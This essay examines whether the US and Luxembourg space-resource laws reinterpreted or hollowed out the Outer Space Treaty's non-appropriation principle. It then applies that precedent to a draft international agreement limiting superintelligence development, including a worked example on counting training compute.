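# National space resource laws as a warning for AI treaties

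## The Outer Space Treaty and the laws on space resources

The Outer Space Treaty sets the basic rules for states' activities in space. It opened for signature in January 1967, while the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to the Moon, and entered into force that October. By 2025, 117 states had ratified it, according to *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements*, by the Bristol law lecturer Mak. One of the treaty's central rules, the non-appropriation principle, bars states from appropriating outer space or celestial bodies. The United States in 2015 and Luxembourg in 2017 nevertheless passed laws that let private companies own the space resources they extract, such as water ice, minerals and metals from the Moon, asteroids and other bodies. Both states remain parties to the treaty and maintain that their laws comply with it.

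The episode is relevant to proposals for an international agreement on AI. If a government can loosen a treaty by passing a law at home, an AI agreement could also lose its practical effect while its text and membership stay the same. If the two laws were instead a lawful reading of a treaty that left the question open, the precedent is much less alarming. Deciding between these accounts requires a careful reading of the treaty and the two laws.

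### The treaty's rules

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes outer space "free for exploration and use by all States", on a basis of equality and with free access to all areas of celestial bodies (United Nations, 2002). States must explore and use space for the benefit of all countries. A government therefore needs nobody's permission to land on the Moon and work there, and it cannot shut others out.

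Article II contains the non-appropriation principle, under which outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty ...". A state may build a base in a crater, but the crater will not become its territory, however long the state occupies it.

Article VI extends the rules to private actors. States bear international responsibility for "national activities" in space even when a company carries them out, and the appropriate state must provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of the company's activities. International law does not usually make governments answerable for their citizens' private business in this way. *One Small Step* (Blount and Robison, 2016) explains that the clause attributes a company's acts to its state, so the state must keep its companies within the limits of Article II. It also recounts the case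 of Nemitz, a US citizen who claimed an asteroid and tried to charge NASA rent for the spot where one of its spacecraft sat. He argued that the treaty bound only states, but he lost the case.

Most lawyers agree that nobody, public or private, can own the Moon or a plot on it. Luxembourg's Council of State (Conseil d'État), which advises on legislation, reported this as the dominant view in *Projet de loi sur l'exploration et l'utilisation des ressources de l'espace* (April 2017). On this view, "national" in Article II covers a state's citizens as well as the state.

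The treaty is less clear about extracted material, because it does not define "appropriation" and the word "resources" does not appear in its articles. The Council of State attributes this to the technology of the late 1960s, when nobody could have mined a celestial body, although some delegations did raise the matter. Blount and Robison add a political reason. Cold War negotiators chose wording that a socialist could read as a promise of communal exploitation and a liberal as room for commerce, and the two sides shared mainly a wish to keep colonial land-grabs out of space. A company that digs up lunar ice is plainly engaged in the "use" that Article I permits, but the treaty does not expressly settle whether selling the ice is also the "appropriation" that Article II forbids.

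### The US law of 2015

President Obama signed the US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act on 25 November 2015. Most of it deals with insurance, liability and the safety of paying passengers on rockets. Title IV, on space resources, takes up little more than a page of US Congress' *Public Law 114–90* (2015).

The title defines a space resource as "an abiotic [nonliving] resource in situ in outer space", including water and minerals. A US citizen engaged in recovering such a resource commercially has a right to whatever they have "obtained", including the right to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it. The space lawyer von der Dunk points out in *The US Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015* that "citizen" includes American companies.

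On a plain reading of the word "obtained", the right begins when the material comes out of the ground, and Congress granted nobody a claim to the deposit itself. This limit is somewhat unclear because the law's definition of a space resource covers material still in place. The Space Review reports that the wording has led to varying interpretations of what a company may own.

Under the Act, a citizen holds this right "in accordance with applicable law, including the international obligations of the United States", which von der Dunk takes as a reference to Article II. Read strictly, the statute gives the miner nothing if the treaty forbids owning extracted material. But Congress had plainly concluded that the treaty does not forbid it, or it would have had no reason to legislate. Section 403 states the "sense of Congress" that, by passing the Act, the United States does not assert sovereignty,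 exclusive rights or jurisdiction over any celestial body, or ownership of one.

Title IV contains no licensing procedure. It instructs the President to facilitate commercial recovery, discourage government barriers to it, and promote the right of citizens to work free from harmful interference. It also gave the President 180 days to report on the powers that federal agencies would need to authorise and supervise companies, as Article VI requires. American companies therefore received their property right before the government had decided how to supervise them.

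### Luxembourg's law of 2017

Article 1 of Luxembourg's *Loi du 20 juillet 2017* (Journal officiel du Grand-Duché de Luxembourg, 2017) is a single sentence: "Les ressources de l'espace sont susceptibles d'appropriation."

The ownership article in Luxembourg's law has been translated into English in two ways. The official translation, the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017), reads "Space resources are capable of being owned." *A Comparative Analysis between the Act on the Exploration and Use of Space Resources...* (Tao, 2018) quotes the article as "capable of being appropriated", though it also uses "owned" in one place. The difference matters because the French text of the Outer Space Treaty, which is as authentic as the English, forbids *appropriation nationale*. In French, the statute therefore permits *appropriation*, the same noun the treaty uses for what it prohibits,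 but a reader of the official English translation would not notice this. The shared noun shows how close the Luxembourg legislators were willing to come to the treaty's own language. It does not prove a conflict, because the treaty's noun applies to outer space and celestial bodies and the statute's to resources, and in French law *appropriation* is an ordinary word for making a thing one's property.

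Under the original bill put before Luxembourg's parliament, space resources could be appropriated "en conformité avec le droit international" (in conformity with international law). Article 1 as enacted lacks those words, but Article 2 allows an operator to act only in accordance with its authorisation and Luxembourg's international obligations.

The rest of the law is a fairly demanding licensing code, which borrows heavily from Luxembourg's rules for banks and other financial firms. Nobody may explore or use space resources without written authorisation for each mission from the ministers in charge of the economy and space activities. The applicant must submit a mission programme and a risk assessment, show how its own funds, an insurer or a bank will cover the risks, and disclose every shareholder with 10 per cent or more. It must also have at least two managers with senior experience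 in the space industry or a related sector. The ministers charge between €5,000 and €500,000 per application, and they withdraw an authorisation that the operator leaves unused for 36 months. They also supervise the mission continuously, as Article VI requires. Operating without authorisation can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €1.25 million.

The two laws differ most in who can qualify. The American law grants rights to US citizens, both individuals and companies. Luxembourg accepts only companies, but their owners can be of any nationality. The applicant must be one of three types of Luxembourg company, or a European Company with its registered office in Luxembourg, and must have its central administration there. An American firm can therefore qualify by founding a subsidiary. Engineering News' *Luxembourg leads Europe with new space mining law* reported that two American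 firms, Deep Space Industries and Planetary Resources, had already done so when the law passed.

Gradoni illustrates the result with a Moon rock in Luxembourg's natural history museum. Apollo 17 brought the rock back, and the United States gave it to Luxembourg as a symbol of "the unity of human endeavor". Under the 2017 law, a Luxembourg company may own and sell similar rocks in Luxembourg if it has the minister's written authorisation.

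### Why the two states acted

Both legislatures wanted to reassure investors. A space-mining company must spend heavily for years before it has anything to sell, and its backers want to know that it will own what it mines. The Congressional Record (2015) for the final House debate reproduces letters from the industry. Chris Lewicki, chief executive of Planetary Resources, praised the bill for "legal certainty regarding property rights in asteroid resources" and expected it to help unlock private support. The company Moon Express predicted new investment. These firms stood to gain from the bill, so their letters are better evidence of what they had asked for than of what the law would achieve.

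The treaty came up only briefly in the speeches against the bill. Donna Edwards, a Democrat from Maryland, worried that Congress was "rushing to establish policy" on space mining without the due diligence its treaty obligations called for. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, spent her speech on passenger safety and taxpayers' exposure to accident claims.

Luxembourg had no launch sites and no major space programme, and Tao reads its law as economic policy, part of a campaign to attract space companies that also included €200 million in funding. The Luxembourg government's *Luxembourg is the first European nation to offer a legal framework* (2017) promised that private operators could "be confident about their rights on resources they extract in space". The Chambre des Députés' *7093 Dossier Complet* records that the government defended the law's legality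 by analogy with fishing crews, who own their catch even though nobody can own the high seas.

Luxembourg's Council of State doubted that the bill would provide the certainty its drafters promised. Luxembourg cannot oblige other states to recognise a title it grants, and its operators would have to launch from, and perhaps land on, another state's territory, where the authorities might confiscate the cargo. The American title has the same weakness because, as von der Dunk notes, it holds only within US jurisdiction. A miner's title is worth more when more governments recognise it, so the first states to pass such laws have a practical reason to want others to follow.

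### The Moon Agreement

An international regime would have dealt with the problem of recognition directly, and states had negotiated the outline of one decades earlier. The Moon Agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1979, covers the Moon and the solar system's other celestial bodies, except the Earth. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". It bars any state, organisation, company or person from owning the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place", though some lawyers argue from the words "in place" that the ban does not cover extracted minerals. The parties also agreed to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of these resources once that was "about to become feasible".

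One of the main purposes of that regime would be to share the benefits equitably among all the parties, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon. Scientific missions had more freedom, and could collect samples and use as much lunar material as they needed to support themselves.

Few states wanted this. The Agreement came into force in 1984 after five ratifications, and Mak counts only 18 in total, none by a major spacefaring nation. India and France signed but did not ratify, and the United States, Russia and China are not parties either. The Council of State recorded that observers regard the Agreement as a failure. Von der Dunk blames the common-heritage idea, which in its original form, in the law of the deep seabed, meant compulsory technology transfers and compulsory sharing of the harvest with countries that had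 not invested. Because Luxembourg never ratified the Agreement, it does not bind the United States or Luxembourg, the first two states to legislate. Any legal objection to their laws therefore has to rest on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which is much less detailed.

### Later laws and the Artemis Accords

Other governments followed. Mak lists a United Arab Emirates federal law, which he dates to 2020, and a 2021 Japanese act on the exploration and development of space resources. Both recognise ownership of extracted material. Italy came next in June 2025 with a general space law, Law No. 89/2025. Mak says it provides for the use of resources and requires operators to share benefits with developing nations, which would make it closer to the language of Article I than the American statute is.

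The American reading has spread most widely through the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for civil space exploration that the United States and seven partners launched in 2020. The signatories reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty and, in Section 10, affirm that extracting space resources is not in itself national appropriation under Article II. Section 11 introduces "safety zones" around operations, in which states coordinate to avoid interfering with one another. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) describes the Accords as a political commitment to apply existing obligations in a broadly similar way, and stresses that they neither amend the treaty nor create binding law.

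Governments have signed the Artemis Accords quickly. Mak counted 56 signatories in September 2025, and Mauritius became the 70th in July 2026. Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The group is large but still well short of the Outer Space Treaty's 117 parties, and signing a political document is easier for a government than ratifying a treaty. China and Russia have not signed. China, one of the few states able to land on the Moon, is pursuing its own lunar programme, the International Lunar Research Station, and has not endorsed the proposition in Section 10.

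## Whether the laws changed the treaty

Critics accuse the United States and Luxembourg of several different things, and evidence for one accusation may not support another. A state interprets a treaty when it works out what an existing rule requires, which every party must do to comply. It unilaterally reinterprets the treaty when it writes into its own law or policy a reading that the other parties have not agreed to, and they remain free to reject that reading. Modification goes further, with the parties' practice replacing the old rule with a new one without a formal amendment. A state breaches a treaty when it acts against a rule that is still in force. A treaty is hollowed out when it loses its practical effect while its text and membership stay the same. This can happen without any breach if enough governments read a rule so narrowly that it no longer restrains anyone.

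The United States and Luxembourg maintained that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty already allowed what they were doing, so the dispute begins with how to interpret the treaty. Neither government tried to amend it. Under Article XV, any party may propose an amendment, which binds the states that accept it once a majority of the parties have done so.

### The Vienna Convention test

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the standard method for interpreting a treaty. The United States has never ratified the Convention, and the Outer Space Treaty predates it, but international courts treat the Convention's rules on interpretation as customary law that binds every state. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 32, the interpreter can use the drafting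 history to confirm that reading, or to help determine the meaning if the text remains ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

Article 31 also requires the interpreter to take account of subsequent practice, meaning what the parties do under the treaty after concluding it, if that practice establishes "the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". In 2018 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, adopted conclusions on how this works. The parties must be aware of and accept a common understanding of the treaty. Not all of them have to act, because silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. Practice that falls short of agreement may still help an interpreter under Article 32, though it usually carries less weight. The Commission presumed that parties who apply a treaty mean to interpret it rather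 than modify it, and said that states have not generally recognised a power to modify treaties by practice.

Two national statutes could not meet this standard by themselves. But a state does not need its treaty partners to agree to a reading the text already supports, so the laws' reading could still have been correct when they passed.

### What Article II forbids

The argument for extraction is that Article II bans only territorial claims. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, says that the ban exists to prevent conflict over competing territorial claims and does not extend to exploiting non-living resources. Hobe and de Man (2017), in *National Appropriation of Outer Space and State Jurisdiction to Regulate the Exploitation*, say that a similar view appears to be the majority view. If Article II covers only territory, it is consistent with the freedom in Article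 I to use space, including commercially.

Another treaty on an area beyond national borders, the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, offers some support. It forbids states to claim the deep seabed "or its resources" and sets up a separate system for mining it, whereas Article II of the Outer Space Treaty does not mention resources. Because the Convention came fifteen years later, the comparison is weak evidence of what diplomats meant in 1967, but it shows that states can ban claims to a place and make separate rules for what people take from it.

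Some defenders of extraction also argue that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit, citing the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. Hobe and de Man urge great care with this argument, because Article I makes that freedom conditional on benefit to all countries, and there is no agreed rule for how a mining company's home state should provide that benefit. A 1996 UN declaration on the benefits of space did not settle the question. Extraction could therefore be lawful under Article II while a particular project still failed to meet the condition in Article I.

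Luxembourg's government relied on the fishing analogy, which has drawn sharper criticism. *A Historical Perspective on Space Resource Exploitation* (Badreddine, 2025) argues that lawyers may use analogies to fill a gap but not to displace a treaty rule, and that the freedom of the high seas was in dispute when diplomats drafted the treaty. The first objection works only if Article II already covers resources, which is the point in dispute. The analogy still shows that ownership without sovereignty is legally possible, but it doesn't prove that the treaty's drafters chose it for the Moon.

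Opponents of extraction rely on the closing words of Article II, "or by any other means", which some scholars take to exclude every kind of exclusive right. A company that sells lunar ice does prevent everyone else from using that ice. But the phrase belongs to a list of methods, and the article bans using those methods to appropriate "outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies". Extracted ice is not a celestial body, however broad the list of methods is. The territorial reading is harder to defend when a company consumes an entire small asteroid, because no celestial body is left for anyone else to use.

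The drafting history does not clearly support either side. Badreddine recounts that during the 1966 negotiations, the French delegate asked whether "use" meant only exploration, such as launching satellites, or also exploitation, such as extracting minerals. The Soviet delegate replied that no human activity on a celestial body could justify national appropriation, and that future developments would bring problems "requiring subsequent solution". Badreddine concedes that this reply could mean either that mining was banned or that mining would not amount to appropriation. Tanzania wanted to postpone the treaty until COPUOS, the UN committee where states negotiate space law by consensus, had studied the use of space further. The US delegate, Arthur Goldberg, called the treaty's provisions "purposely broad".

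Badreddine nevertheless concludes that the original treaty prohibited space mining. Pershing, in *Interpreting the Outer Space Treaty's Non-Appropriation Principle*, largely agrees and adds that states did not generally regard Article II as ambiguous at the time. Pershing cites the Cold War fear that the United States or the Soviet Union would gain rights to celestial bodies and launch nuclear weapons from them. That fear explains a ban on taking territory better than a ban on taking minerals, and the French question is hard to reconcile with a clear shared understanding. The records are more consistent with negotiators having noticed the problem and left it for later.

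The most serious objection to the national laws is that governments may lack the power to grant title to resources in space. Luxembourg's Council of State considered an analogy with national mining laws such as the US General Mining Act of 1872, under which a miner can own minerals without owning the land. Badreddine reports that the Council rejected the analogy because a government grants such rights over territory where it is sovereign, and no government is sovereign in space. The Council concluded that ownership of extracted resources was not definitively settled.

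Hobe and de Man approach the same problem through jurisdiction, a state's legal power to make rules. Most authors hold that a state needs a recognised basis for making laws that apply beyond its borders. A state cannot use territory as that basis in space, because Article II prevents it from having any there. Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction over the spacecraft on its registry and their crews. On this reasoning, Congress can tell an American company how to behave on the Moon, but its power to decide who owns lunar ice is much less clear.

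Defenders of these laws can answer that governments already protect property their citizens acquire outside any state's territory, such as fish caught on the high seas. The title granted under American law holds only within US jurisdiction, so in practice it mostly means that American courts will recognise the miner as owner. This answer is persuasive as long as the title does little more than that. If a government used a title it had granted to drive a foreign competitor away from a lunar deposit, it would come much closer to exercising sovereignty there.

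Judging by the treaty's text and drafting history, the two laws rest on a defensible reading of an unsettled rule, though not the only one. A breach is therefore hard to establish, particularly because no international court has ruled on the question and the American statute makes the miner's right subject to US treaty obligations.

### Moon rocks and NASA's purchases

States had handled extracted material long before 2015. American astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, Soviet probes returned smaller samples, and both governments treated the material as their own. Sotheby's sold three Soviet-collected fragments in New York in 1993. Other states did not treat any of this as a violation of Article II. But most of the collecting was scientific, and Article I protects scientific investigation separately, so other states' acceptance of it does not imply that they would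 accept a mining industry.

Pershing argues that state behaviour has since created an exception for extracted resources, "now arguably recognized in customary international law". Custom requires a general and consistent practice that states accept as law. This route is easier than Article 31 because it does not require the agreement of every party to a treaty. The International Court of Justice has said that a new custom can form quickly, but also that, for a rule to be customary, states should generally have treated conduct inconsistent with it as a breach. In 2025 Badreddine counted only four states with laws permitting extraction, and other governments disputed that such laws were valid. This evidence supports little more than Pershing's "arguably".

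In April 2020 President Trump signed an executive order stating that the United States did not view outer space as a global commons. The order also directed the Secretary of State to negotiate arrangements with other countries (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*, 2026). The Artemis Accords followed in October.

NASA meanwhile offered to buy lunar soil. A company would collect a small sample, photograph it and transfer ownership to NASA on the Moon, without having to return it to Earth. In December 2020 the agency chose four bids worth $25,001 in total. Lunar Outpost, a Colorado company, asked for one dollar. The Japanese company ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary asked for $5,000 each, and Masten Space Systems of California asked for $15,000.

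NASA had little need for the soil. Jim Bridenstine, its administrator at the time, said openly that the purpose was to establish a norm that companies may extract and sell resources in compliance with the Outer Space Treaty. In the terms of Article 31, he was trying to create subsequent practice. The small sums do not matter legally, and neither does NASA's intention to set a precedent, since governments often act to promote the law they want. But a purchase shows only what the buyer's government believes, and Article 31 would require the other parties to the treaty to accept that interpretation. The practice also consisted mostly of contracts, since nobody had delivered any soil by the end of 2025. Two ispace landers had crashed, Lunar Outpost's rover had never left a lander that fell on its side, and Masten had gone bankrupt.

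### How other states responded

Russia was the most prominent early critic. It attacked the American law in a paper submitted to COPUOS in 2016, and after the 2020 executive order its space agency, Roscosmos, compared American policy to colonial expropriation. But Russia was not uniformly hostile to space mining. In 2019 one of its deputy prime ministers said it had offered Luxembourg an agreement to cooperate in extracting resources in space.

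Other governments responded by asking for negotiations. According to Riordan and colleagues, space resources reached the agenda of the COPUOS Legal Subcommittee through a Belgian proposal in 2017. Two years later Belgium and Greece proposed a working group. Some delegations opposed it because they considered existing law sufficient and feared that new rules would hinder innovation, but the subcommittee established the group in 2021. The Space Review interprets the group's mandate as a consensus admission that the Outer Space Treaty does not deal adequately with resources. If so, the admission counts against both the view that the treaty plainly permits mining and the view that it plainly forbids it.

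After the main COPUOS session of 2025, the NSS (2025), an American space advocacy group, reported that member states still disagreed over whether the national laws were compatible with Article II. In *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025), who work at a university run by Russia's foreign ministry, find that states' positions are moving further apart on private ownership, safety zones, benefit sharing and the need for an international body. They ask whether universal space law is fragmenting.

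Yet many critics now also work on the terms for extraction. Russia and China have both submitted proposals for the working group's principles, according to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a web page of UNOOSA, the UN office that supports COPUOS. A government can help draft mining rules without conceding that the 2015 and 2017 laws were valid, but taking part makes it harder to argue that all extraction is unlawful.

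The 77 signatures on the Artemis Accords are the best evidence of agreement with the American reading, because each signatory has affirmed it in writing. But other parties to the Outer Space Treaty openly dispute that reading, so the signatures do not establish the agreement of the parties. Subsequent practice has therefore not changed the treaty's meaning under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The case for modification is even weaker, because modification would require stronger evidence.

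### The COPUOS draft principles

The working group is now trying to write principles that all COPUOS members can accept. Its chair, the Australian space lawyer Steven Freeland, published a consolidated draft in September 2026. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) explains that the draft selects, combines or removes earlier alternatives, and that states can still revise it. The principles will not be binding. The working group is due to finish them in 2027. COPUOS must then agree to them by consensus before the General Assembly can adopt them.

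*Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, an earlier version by Freeland and Ahmed from July 2025, shows the disagreement over Article II. The chair and vice-chair divided the document into a part on which there seemed to be a general common understanding and a part on which there was none. The first part restates the non-appropriation principle almost word for word and adds that nothing in the principles authorises national appropriation. It also declares outer space free for all states "to conduct space resource activities", which the draft defines to include extraction and exploitation.

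The central American claim, that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation under Article II", was in the other part. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that it was still there in the October 2025 draft. The delegations were thus closer to accepting that states may extract resources than to agreeing on why Article II allows it. Ownership was even less settled, appearing only in square brackets, which mark contested wording, on a list of subjects that states might take up later.

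The July draft included bracketed text that supported critics of the national laws. One clause, in the preamble, described space resources as "an integral part of outer space", which would arguably mean that Article II protects them as well as the ground they lie in. Another would have made clear that the principles do not affect states' existing rights and obligations, so that governments could agree on how to mine without conceding the older legal argument.

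### Testing for hollowing out

The treaty remains formally intact. No party has left, and the working group's drafts repeat the non-appropriation principle. Congress also disclaimed sovereignty in its own statute, which a government would have little reason to do if it thought the rule no longer applied.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because extraction remains marginal, so hardly anyone has yet had an opportunity to profit from breaking the rule. The real test of the principle will come when two operators want the same patch of ice, and a decade without lunar mining cannot show how governments will behave then.

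Diplomats who once argued about whether companies may mine in space now spend much of their time on how companies should do it, although the treaty's parties never decided whether mining was allowed. In 2019, a group of experts and officials convened in The Hague adopted a set of "building blocks" for future rules, which assumed that extraction was permissible if it respected Article II. Riordan and colleagues call them a key reference for the UN negotiations. *Space Resources*, from the International Institute of Space Law, the main professional association in the field, describes those who oppose extraction entirely as "inevitably on the wrong side of history" and says a consensus seems to have emerged. That overstates the agreement, since *Space Mining in Practice*, from the European Society of International Law, still calls the legality of space mining highly controversial among states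 and experts.

So far the shift has affected only the disputed part of the non-appropriation principle, and the undisputed core, the ban on owning territory, still holds. Pershing expects economic pressure to lead next to a second reinterpretation that would let private parties own land and unextracted resources. Safety zones could have a similar effect if a company could keep others away from a valuable site indefinitely. The principle would then have lost most of its practical effect on the parts of the Moon that anyone wants, and it would be fair to call it hollowed out, but the evidence does not support that description today.

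Israel, in *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, thinks the substance of the American law matters less than the структural change it reflects in how space law is made, and by whom. States negotiated the Outer Space Treaty at the United Nations when governments were almost the only actors in space. In 2015 Congress acted first, at the request of companies, and the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) took up the subject afterwards. Some governments that accept the American reading still want COPUOS to have the leading role. The Czech Republic has signed the Artemis Accords, yet in April 2026 its delegation described COPUOS as "the primary and most legitimate forum" for legal problems in space, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

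## The argument from space law to AI agreements

### The Outer Space Treaty in debates about AI

Writers on AI have mostly cited the Outer Space Treaty as an encouraging example. Its best-known advocate among them is Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind who now directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) pointed out that Washington and Moscow agreed on the treaty in the middle of the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the Moon. She concluded that people working on AI should not assume a global agreement is impossible today. She counted the treaty's limited scope as a strength, because its drafters agreed on something even though the future was hard to predict. In the BCG Henderson Institute interview *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she rejected nuclear arms control as an analogy for AI and again offered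 the treaty as a model for cooperation between rivals.

Harding conceded in 2020 that the treaty would probably not last as a framework, partly because its drafters had not foreseen private space companies or their "acquisition and sale of assets". She did not mention the American and Luxembourg laws, which were already in force. She also said the treaty established that the exploitation of space belongs to the world and not to any nation or company, though its text does not fully settle this. When Quartz covered her proposal, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation replied that fixed rules for AI would probably be wrong or go out of date, so governments would also need a body that could adjust them.

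Harding later expanded her case into a book, *AI Needs You*. Chesterman (2025), a law professor in Singapore, reviewed it in *Silicon Sovereigns* and called space a curious example for an author who wants the public to have more say over technology. He wrote that private interests now drive space exploration and that Elon Musk, also a leading figure in AI, dominates the American programme. He thinks the most important divide in AI governance may be between public and private power. American space companies asked Congress for the 2015 Act, so his objection fits the history of the resource laws, although it does not concern them.

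A sharper disagreement took place on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss risks from AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, argued there for an agreement on autonomous weapons in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* (2020). In the comments he called the space treaty and the bioweapons convention "almost unreservedly good" because they had made the world more stable and left their industries healthy. One commenter, who had interviewed space law experts a few years earlier, remembered the treaty as a major obstacle to industry because it made private property in space almost impossible. He also said it was so ambiguous and had so little binding power that none of those experts expected it to hold up in the long run.

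This critic thus mainly feared that the treaty restricted companies too much, the opposite of the worry about hollowing out. His two complaints are compatible, since doubts about ownership can deter investors even if nobody would enforce a ban. Another participant answered that any fault lay with governments for failing to update the treaty. The critic replied that this failure was predictable, because laws are much harder to abolish than to enact, and that people who propose a law are responsible for its predictable effects. Advocates of an AI agreement face the same difficulty if they expect later governments to fix its wording.

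Some writers on AI also want to change space law itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests restricting "offworld resource grabs" before AI speeds up the settlement of space. But no one appears to have published the argument that the 2015 and 2017 laws are a warning for AI treaties, so anyone assessing it must reconstruct it.

### The premises of the argument

The reconstructed argument has four premises. First, an AI agreement will contain terms that are open to interpretation. Second, states with leading AI companies will gain from reading those terms narrowly. Third, no body will be able to settle what the terms mean. Fourth, other states will copy a narrow reading instead of resisting it. If all four are true, an AI agreement could lose its practical effect, as critics fear the Outer Space Treaty will.

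No such agreement exists, but a detailed draft can be used to test the premises. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers extinction a likely result of building ASI. They present the text as an illustration and its figures as best guesses, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

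Even this careful draft contains many terms that are open to interpretation. It bars parties from permitting activities that "materially advance toward ASI" and requires them to restrict research into training methods that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the computing power it needs. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery remains permitted if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". A company could easily develop a method for a drug-discovery model that also improved general-purpose models, and its government could argue that the work was permitted. Negotiators sometimes choose vague wording on purpose. The Space Review's *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty* describes that treaty's vagueness as a calculated strategic move, and rivals bargaining over AI would have similar reasons to leave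 their disagreements unresolved.

The premise about incentives is less certain. Governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage, according to Chesterman, and the same fear could lead them to read a treaty narrowly. But Congress put no American in danger when it adopted its reading of Article II. A government that joined an AI agreement because it feared superintelligence would weaken its own protection by reading the agreement narrowly, and its rivals could use the same reading. The incentive is stronger for a government that never shared the fear. Scher and colleagues expect some reluctant states to join because of American and Chinese influence, and would use sanctions where necessary. A later government might also doubt a danger that its predecessor took seriously.

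The Outer Space Treaty has no body to settle its meaning. In *Governing Outer Space*, Sandler (2025) proposes adding a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of member states that many other treaties provide for. An AI agreement could have the same gap. Chesterman sees no political will to create an AI agency as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact did not mention such an agency.

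Scher and colleagues fill the gap with two bodies. A Coalition Technical Body would interpret the research restrictions and propose changes to technical definitions. An Executive Council above it, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. These bodies could overrule a smaller country that tried to reinterpret the agreement, but not the United States or China.

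The space record only partly supports the idea that when one state passes a law, others copy it. A few governments have passed similar laws, and *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) suggests that common practice in space could grow into customary law, as much of maritime law did. McGill University's *After Artemis II* predicts that the position in the Artemis Accords will come to carry weight as state practice as the programme progresses. However, China and Russia have not joined the Accords, and an article from the Stimson Center argues that rules don't work if only a state's friends follow them.

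Many of the states that did not copy the laws put up only limited resistance. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*, an analysis of proposals from governments and observer organisations, found that most non-Western countries wanted safeguards against a first-come, first-served system. Yet even where fears of exhausting the resources were most prominent, countries asked for a fair share of the benefits rather than a freeze on mining. Under an AI treaty, a government might copy a reading it considered wrong just to keep its own companies from falling behind.

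### A worked example: what counts as training

Scher and colleagues measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, known as post-training. Runs below these limits need advance approval if they exceed 10²² FLOP. Chip clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips must be in declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor them.

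The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves. This explicitly includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters based on the results. Generating the attempts can take far more computation than making the adjustments.

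Suppose Congress passes a law declaring that only the adjustments "optimize" anything, so that generating the attempts falls outside the definition. An American company then plans to post-train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, spending 90 per cent of it on attempts. If both the attempts and the adjustments count, the project uses five times the permitted amount. Under the new law, only 5 × 10²² FLOP count, which is half the limit.

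American lawyers could defend this law, but the other parties would have the better case. The draft mentions "data generation" in its definition of the methods used to create frontier models, but not in its definition of a training run. The lawyers could argue that the omission was deliberate, much as defenders of space mining contrast Article II with the treaty wording on seabed resources. But the definition of a training run covers "any" computational process, and it includes self-play, in which a model learns from data it generates itself. The American reading of Article II has more support in the article's text than this law would have in the draft.

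China could block the project without waiting for a ruling. The project would still exceed 10²² FLOP, so it would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The company would also struggle to avoid the inspectors. By the drafters' estimate, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need about a year to finish the project. Finishing in a week would take roughly 800 chips, which the company could legally keep only in a declared facility.

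The head of the technical body could also lower the post-training limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The project would exceed a limit of 10²² FLOP even under the American count. The lower limit would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States could block that approval.

Any party could also open a formal dispute. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the draft's consensus rule has no exception for a member accused of a violation, so the United States could block a finding against itself.

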